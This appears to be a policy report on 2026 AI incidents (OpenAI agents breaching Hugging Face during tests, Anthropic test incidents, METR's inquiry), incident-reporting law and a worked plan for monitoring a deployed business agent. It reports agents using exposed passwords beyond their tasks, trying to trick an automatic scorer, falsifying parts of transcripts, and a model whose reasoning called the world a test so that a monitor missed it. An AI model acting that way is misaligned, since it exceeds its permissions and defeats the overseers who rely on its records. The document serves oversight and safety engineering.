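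A model may behave well because it recognises a test, but it may also behave badly in the real world while its reasoning describes the world as a test. Anthropic found that a new monitor, designed to read models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. A crash investigator uses a pilot's testimony but also checks it against the flight recorder. A monitor could similarly compare the model's reasoning with an independent record of its network connections.

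### Would a duty to notify have warned anyone?

US airlines must tell the organisations they work with about hazards those organisations could help control. OpenAI did something similar on 6 July, when it told the supplier of its package store about a flaw. The supplier could fix the flaw, but the warning did not help Hugging Face.

An earlier warning might have helped Hugging Face. On 26 May, 46 days before the agents entered its main systems, other OpenAI agents found six exposed Hugging Face passwords and used them to create files on its site. OpenAI has found no connection between the May activity and the July attack. But if warned, Hugging Face could have cancelled those passwords and looked for others, including the 14 that agents found in public on 10 July. A duty to notify would have helped only if someone at OpenAI knew in May that the agents were using Hugging Face accounts, which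 is unclear from OpenAI's report.

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular. If somebody had noticed the January incident at the time, Irregular could have checked its other tests for the same error and perhaps prevented the later incidents. United knew about its crew's narrow escape in 1974, but Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, so a duty to report could not have helped before then.

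Meta and Google also had incidents in tests run by Irregular. A warning about Anthropic's tests might have helped them, depending on when their own tests took place and whether their incidents had the same cause. A duty copied directly from aviation might not have required Anthropic to warn them, because neither company could have fixed Anthropic's tests. Irregular was in a better position to warn them, since it knew which other customers used its tests. A notification rule for AI would therefore have to cover testing contractors as well as developers.

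In this case, a public announcement worked faster than any private notice. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July did not mention Irregular's fault, but it prompted Anthropic to search its own records and find three incidents within three days. The announcement was also available to companies that had no contract with OpenAI.

### Which facts depend on the companies' own accounts

Records from Hugging Face and OpenAI support the central facts of the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its logs, and its dates for the agents' entry and the end of the attack agree with OpenAI's, but some of the times differ. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recorded a command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI puts what may be the same step at 11:34.

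METR's investigation was more independent but tightly limited. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received over a thousand very long records and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

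METR says its report notes anything missing that is important to its conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text. Air accident investigators would not have this worry in the same way, because they do not need the manufacturer's invitation.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks. METR concludes they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This matters for monitoring because a company that guards only the answers may overlook attempts to influence the scoring.

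METR and OpenAI also describe the reliability of the records differently. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately used. Both statements could be true, since a complete log can still give a false account of what happened. Either way, investigators need some records that the agents cannot influence.

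METR did not examine the events of May or OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. This report therefore relies on the company's account for what its staff knew, why they let the tests continue, and everything about the pause of the long-horizon model.

Most of what is public about Anthropic's incidents likewise comes from Anthropic. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully answered most of his questions. He had asked, among other things, whether anybody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whether anyone had been responsible for checking the logs. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether nobody noticed the warning signs or somebody noticed and dismissed them.

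Anthropic has given METR more freedom than OpenAI did. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees access broadly similar to that of its own risk staff. They can publish findings on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

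### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. The company would have shut everything down faster with a complete list of where each version was running, and it is now building tools to find and stop tests across the company.

OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a decision should come within about an hour of detection. Staff must therefore justify continuing, whereas engineers before *Challenger*'s last flight had to prove that launching was unsafe.

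On 19 July the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, so that rule would have required a pause by about 13:03. Responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, and by 14:43 agents had read 956 passwords and other secrets from OpenAI's systems. The rule might have prevented those reads, but its time limit will be hard to keep if false alarms are frequent.

Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July and later paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before each test that the environment is closed, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model which systems it may attack, and monitor the test as it runs. By 31 August, the company had resumed outside tests under these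 rules, but some training environments had not yet been reviewed.

Both companies have added automatic monitors, but people still have to decide what to do with many of the warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings about its training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

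## What would monitoring of deployed AI look like on these principles?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of their new safeguards themselves. The law requires less, and most of its reporting duties begin only after harm has happened. The table lists the main rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay, since August 2025 |
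| EU code of practice | Developers of these models who choose to sign | Assign responsibility for risk and report serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on the system throughout its life | In practice from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities | Within 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; same start dates |
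| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Report safety incidents to the state | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed in September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Voluntary, with no legal force |

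Mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is recent. Only China and the EU had adopted it by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

High-risk systems are mostly those used in sensitive areas, such as hiring and policing, or built into regulated products. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The EU did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but they will probably have little effect until those rules apply. European Commission's *Article 72* gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first companies need one. Spain's regulator already has a guide, in which it asks for indicators, automatic alerts, regular performance tests, trained supervisors and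 a contingency plan, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories to the code must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Having different people own and check a risk would avoid one weakness of aviation's accountable executive, who controls both safety and the budget.

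The EU rules leave out most near misses. They define a serious incident, as quoted in DLA Piper (2025), as an event that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. An agent that tries to empty a customer's bank account and fails has probably caused none of these. California's law goes slightly further and includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

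OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the law covered that incident but may not cover future ones. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission would already have known the number if it had a complete reporting system.

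*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes that one system causes one event. It cites German fuel sellers, whose pricing programs reacted to one another and pushed up prices without explicit coordination. Each program may have worked as intended, in which case no supplier would have had a failure to report.

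### One service, a million tasks a day

A company that wants to find hazards before they cause harm therefore has to do more than the law requires. Suppose a supplier runs an agent for thousands of small businesses, including the bakery. The agent answers emails, orders stock, plans deliveries and pays invoices, completing a million tasks a day. The supplier replaces the underlying model about every 30 days. The rates below are invented, but the supplier could do the same calculations with real ones.

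### Describing the system and listing its hazards

As in a safety management system, the supplier first describes the operation: the model, its instructions, tools and permissions, the businesses that use it, and the people who can intervene. It then needs a systematic way to search that description for hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends Leveson's systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for this.

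The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the system's commands and feedback, and ask four questions about how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command. The table shows the four questions applied to the command "pay this invoice".

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
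| What if the agent doesn't give the command? | The flour mill goes unpaid and stops deliveries. |
| What if it gives the command when it shouldn't? | It pays a forged invoice. |
| What if the timing or order is wrong? | It pays before the owner has approved the amount. |
| What if the command lasts too long or stops too soon? | A weekly payment continues after the contract ends. |

An agent with 50 commands would need 200 such questions. They apply even when no part has broken, so asking them could reveal a fault like the one that destroyed the Mars Polar Lander.

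Plausible answers go into a hazard log, along with the controls for each hazard, the person responsible, an indicator and the date of the last check. For forged invoices, the control might be a separate program that holds any payment to an unfamiliar account until the business owner approves it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend putting an independent check like this between the agent and every outside action, where the agent cannot change it or switch it off. They also suggest describing the agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's and giving it no more authority than an unknown computer account.

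### Setting alert levels

The number of improper payments the payment check stops each day is also an indicator. Suppose the average is 400. If the attempts were independent, the daily count would have a standard deviation of √400, or 20, and an alert line three standard deviations above the average would be at 460.

But one wave of forged invoices can reach many businesses on the same day, so the real counts will vary more. If the standard deviation is 40, counts on ordinary days will cross the 460 line about 24 times a year. A line at 520 would give a false alarm about once every two years. The supplier should therefore calculate its lines from the variation it observes. It should also keep a fixed target on the chart to guard against drift.

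Pan and colleagues found the same problem in Californian records of 479 times that self-driving test cars left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month. Once they allowed for the extra variation, they could no longer distinguish that fall from no change.

They also point out that a count can't be converted to a rate unless somebody records how much the system was used. If businesses ask the agent to pay twice as many invoices, 800 blocked payments may be no worse than 400 were before. The supplier therefore needs to count attempted payments as well as tasks.

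### Reviewing ordinary work

An alert line covers only what someone has thought to measure. Resilience engineers would also study ordinary work, as airline observers do in the cockpit. Suppose a system runs a million tasks a day, and reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no harmful action. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000 (at 95% confidence), or 1,500 harmful actions a day. If reviewers notice only 60% of the harmful actions they read, the 2,000 reviews are equivalent to 1,200 perfect ones, and the limit rises to 2,500 a day.

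The table shows how many reviews without a harmful finding the supplier would need to establish lower limits.

| Upper limit on harmful actions per day | Reviews needed if reviewers catch everything | Reviews needed if they catch 60% | Time at 2,000 reviews a day, catching 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,333 | 2 days |
| 100 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 25 days |
| 10 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 250 days |
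| 1 | 3 million | 5 million | Nearly 7 years |

The supplier changes the model every 30 days, so it can collect at most 60,000 reviews of each version. Even if reviewers find no harmful actions, the supplier can conclude only that the version takes at most about 83 harmful actions a day, and it can conclude this only when it is about to replace that version.

The supplier also has to find out what share of harmful actions its reviewers catch. It could mix 100 tasks with known harmful actions into their queue. If they catch 60, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%. If the reviewers then found no harmful actions in a day's 2,000 reviews, the upper limit on harmful actions that day would be between about 2,100 and 3,000. Real cases may be harder to recognise than planted ones, so the supplier should treat the result as optimistic.

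Reviewers should record what each customer was trying to do as well as whether the agent did harm. They may find that some businesses now use the agent to sort job applications. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's draft guidance would treat a general-purpose agent service as high-risk unless its documents, marketing and contracts consistently excluded such uses. A supplier that compares its documents with how customers use the service will find any mismatch before a regulator does.

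### Looking where harm is more likely

Most tasks can't do much damage. Suppose 20,000 of the day's tasks involve a payment, a deletion or a password, and these account for 80 of the day's 100 harmful actions. Reviewers who check 2,000 random tasks a day and catch 60% of the harmful actions they see would find about one every eight days. If they took 1,500 of those reviews from the risky tasks instead, they would find three or four a day.

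The other 500 daily reviews should remain random, because targeted review finds only the kinds of harm that somebody expected. Over 30 days they add up to 15,000. If reviewers catch 60% of harmful actions and find none in that sample, the upper limit for the whole service is about 333 harmful actions a day, compared with 83 if all the reviews had been random. The supplier learns much more about its known hazards but has a weaker check on unknown ones. That seems a good trade, since the supplier can fix the problems it finds, but one with a very new kind of agent might prefer to split its reviews evenly.

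### Deciding which near misses matter

The supplier could count an event as a near miss if a control stopped a harmful action, a harmful action failed only by luck, the agent exceeded its permissions without doing damage, or someone found a control switched off. A high-reliability organisation would examine all of these events, and nuclear precursor analysis offers a way to rank them.

Suppose the agent tries to pay a forged invoice for £40,000, and the approval check stops it. That check fails once in 200 cases, and the bank's fraud check would miss three in ten, so the chance of a loss was 0.005 × 0.3, or about 1 in 670. In another case the approval check fails, and the payment bounces only because the forger mistyped the account number. An analyst would not count the typing error as a defence, because it was luck. That leaves only the bank's fraud check, so the chance of a loss was 3 in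 10. By this measure the second event was 200 times as serious as the first, although neither business lost any money.

The supplier could send every event above 1 in 100 to a senior manager the same day. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the defences fail independently. If the supplier replaced the approval program with a second copy of the agent's model, one good forgery might get past both, so an analyst should treat them as a single defence.

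### Collecting reports and warning others

Confidential reporting, a practice from aviation, can reveal problems that engineers and reviewers know about but no log will record, such as a test shortened to meet a deadline. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers and monthly updates on what happened to their reports. The supplier should offer something similar to its contractors and its customers' staff, including the bakery's driver. It should also have a second person recheck a random sample of the warnings that reviewers dismiss, because Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some.

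The idea of hazard notices comes from the American aviation rule, but the supplier should send them more widely than that rule requires. For example, an accounting tool might change the order in which it lists account numbers, causing the agent to pay the wrong firm. The aviation rule would require the supplier to tell the toolmaker, who can fix the problem. The supplier should also tell the model's developer, whose other customers may be at risk, and every business that uses the tool. If criminals could exploit the fault, the supplier might tell the toolmaker first and set a date, perhaps 30 days later, by which it will tell everyone else.

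Companies may hesitate to admit incidents to a regulator. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should help a little, but American pilots who report honest mistakes have stronger protection, because they also escape most penalties.

### Who can stop the service?

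An agent that does a million tasks a day does about 700 a minute. If a fault makes one task in 100 harmful, the agent will do about 200 harmful tasks in half an hour and 3,300 in an eight-hour night. The supplier can't wait until morning for a manager to decide, so it should adopt the flight deck's rule and let any reviewer on duty stop the agent without permission.

The engineers first have to make the agent safe to pause. An agent that halts halfway through an order may have taken a customer's money without ordering the goods. The pause should let the agent finish or reverse the task it has started, and reviewers should be able to suspend one tool or one kind of task. A needless half-hour pause in the risky tasks would delay about 400 of them, while stopping the whole service would delay about 20,000 tasks. Reviewers will hesitate less to order a pause if a false alarm delays fewer tasks.

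Any restart should need approval from a named executive, or a named deputy at night, who should record the reason. The supplier should also hold unannounced drills, as resilience engineers would recommend, and time how long staff take to stop payments.

### When reviewers run out of time

At five minutes a task, 24 reviewers can read about 2,000 tasks in seven hours. Suppose a new model raises the number of tasks that need targeted review from 1,500 to 2,000 a day. With the 500 chosen at random, reviewers would have 2,500 to read, and could finish in the same hours only by spending four minutes on each. The number of completed reviews would rise by a quarter, which might look like an improvement, but each task would get a fifth less time.

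This is decompensation, the pattern Woods describes in which output looks normal while spare capacity disappears. The supplier can detect it by tracking minutes per review and the share of planted cases that reviewers catch. The supplier should also decide in advance what happens when reviewers fall behind. For example, if the oldest unread alert has waited 24 hours, the agent could stop taking new payment tasks until reviewers catch up.

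### A new analysis for each model

Under the American aviation rule on revised systems, the supplier would review the hazard log at every model update and retest the controls that the update could affect. Pan and colleagues apply the same principle to changes in instructions, tools and policies.

The supplier can then release the model in stages. Suppose it gives the new version a random 1% of tasks for a week. At the old rate, the payment check would stop about 28 improper payments by that version. If the rate doubled, the check would stop about 56, which the supplier would probably notice. A 50% rise, to 42, could easily be chance once the supplier allows for the usual extra variation. In a second week at 10% of tasks, the same rise would take the count from 280 to 420, which is very unlikely to be chance.

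This caution also limits the damage. If the new version caused 50 extra harmful actions a day at full scale, a week at 10% would cause about 35 instead of 350. But the two trial weeks take up almost half the time before the next update. If a supplier can't finish checking one version before the next arrives, it is updating too often for this kind of monitoring.

### Which proposals have people tried?

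Researchers have proposed several of these elements separately, and some have been put into practice more fully than others. Nobody appears to have tested a combined programme like the supplier's.

| Proposal | Adopted for advanced AI? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-theoretic hazard analysis | Not described in detail in developers' published safety frameworks | Google tried it on the reliability of its services |
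| Independent auditing | Only in limited forms | Not for its effect on incidents |
| Reliability engineering | Some methods, but not as a full programme | On records of self-driving cars, among other cases |
| Safety cases | In Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks | Mostly sketches so far |
| Embedded evaluators | At Anthropic since October 2026 | Not for their effect on incidents |

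#### Hazard analysis

Mylius found that AI developers' published safety frameworks described workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but no systematic way to identify hazards. He reports that two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects in a service. Google judged that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is impressive for so little work, but Google made the judgement in hindsight and about ordinary software. A stronger test would give two teams the same AI system and amount of time, let only one use STPA, and compare how well each team's list of hazards anticipated later incidents.

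Mylius also applied the method to an imagined company whose agent could read secret code. He concluded that the method could find causes that less structured methods may miss, and suggested that language models could do more of the work. That would reduce the human effort needed, but a model that helps to analyse another copy of itself may overlook the same things as that copy.

#### Reliability engineering

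The paper by Pan and colleagues is a perspective, not a trial. Its most useful proposal is a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, a closed loop in which staff record each failure, find the cause, make a change and check whether the failure rate falls. The self-driving example shows that the statistics can be applied to real records. But drivers sometimes choose when to take over, so fewer takeovers could mean better software or less cautious drivers.

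Pan and colleagues count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. Counting these cases could reveal problems early, because the same reasoning may produce a wrong answer next time. But they accept that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, so reviewers also need records the agent can't alter.

#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the idea in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the name without much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are one part of the evidence for its safety. In their safety cases, AI researchers tend to argue that a finished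 model is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong with it.

This criticism is persuasive, particularly since models can sometimes recognise tests. It also weakens the usual argument for adopting safety cases, which is that other dangerous industries use them. AI companies can't rely on those industries' experience if they use a different method. Even in those industries, long use doesn't prove that safety cases prevent accidents.

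The supplier could use its monitoring to keep a safety case up to date. If the case includes the claim that the approval check fails in no more than one payment in 200, someone would have to revise that claim whenever a month's results didn't support it.

#### Auditors and embedded evaluators

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts to examine companies' confidential records and check their safety claims. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

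Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. A yearly audit of the supplier would examine only one of the year's 12 models. They would attach conditions to each finding and let it lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They recommend occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of fast-changing software.

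Embedded evaluators can watch the work as it happens, so the six METR employees at Anthropic may hear about a problem before it appears in a report. Perrow worried that the Berkeley researchers had grown too close to their hosts, and the same could happen to these evaluators. Anthropic could reduce that risk by rotating them and letting an outside body choose them. The arrangement is also voluntary, so the company is free to end it.

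### Cost, privacy, alert overload and empty paperwork

Keeping 24 reviewers on duty every day of the year takes about 40 employees. At £50,000 each, they would cost £2 million a year, or about half a penny per task. A smaller supplier with 10,000 tasks a day would pay about 55 pence per task for the same team, because the number of reviews needed to establish a given rate doesn't fall with the number of customers. Small suppliers could share reviewers, or the model's developer could run the reviews for all of them. The bakery doesn't need its own programme, since its owner can read all 20 of the day's tasks.

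Privacy is a harder objection, because reviewers would read other people's emails and invoices. At 2,000 random reviews a day, a business with 20 tasks a day would have one reviewed about every 25 days. The supplier can hide names and account numbers, restrict who sees the full record and log every time someone opens it. But the supplier must keep enough detail to reconstruct an incident, as Pan and colleagues note.

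Letting customers opt out of review would respect their wishes but weaken the evidence. If they withheld 100,000 tasks a day, reviewers would learn nothing about those tasks from a random sample of the rest, and criminals would have good reason to opt out. A fair compromise would let customers refuse human review but not automatic checks, and would limit what the agent could do for those who refused. Article 72 leaves a similar gap by exempting the sensitive operational data of police forces that use AI. An independent reviewer with security clearance should check those systems, because mistakes in them can lead to wrongful detention.

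Any system that monitors everything risks producing more alerts than people can review. The supplier can block plainly forbidden actions automatically, send serious alerts to people and only record the rest. It then has to check a sample of the recorded alerts for harmful actions. Suppose it records 5,000 minor alerts a day and reviewers read a random 100 of them. If reviewers recognise 60% of the harmful actions in the alerts they read, and find none in 30 days, there could still be about eight harmful actions a day among the recorded alerts. The supplier can decide whether that is acceptable or whether reviewers should read more.

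The most serious objection is that companies will produce the documents and change nothing. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had missed the fire risk. Feakins and colleagues call an exercise that only confirms what everyone already believes "paper safety".

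In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that European law could encourage this, because its most demanding duties for AI developers rest on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies claim.

Inspectors can do this by testing the monitoring itself. They could plant a harmful task without warning and see whether reviewers find it, or ask the newest reviewer on a night shift to stop payments. They could also choose a dismissed warning at random and ask who saw it, what they decided and what changed as a result. A company can write a hazard log in a week, but it will struggle to pass these tests unless its staff use the log.
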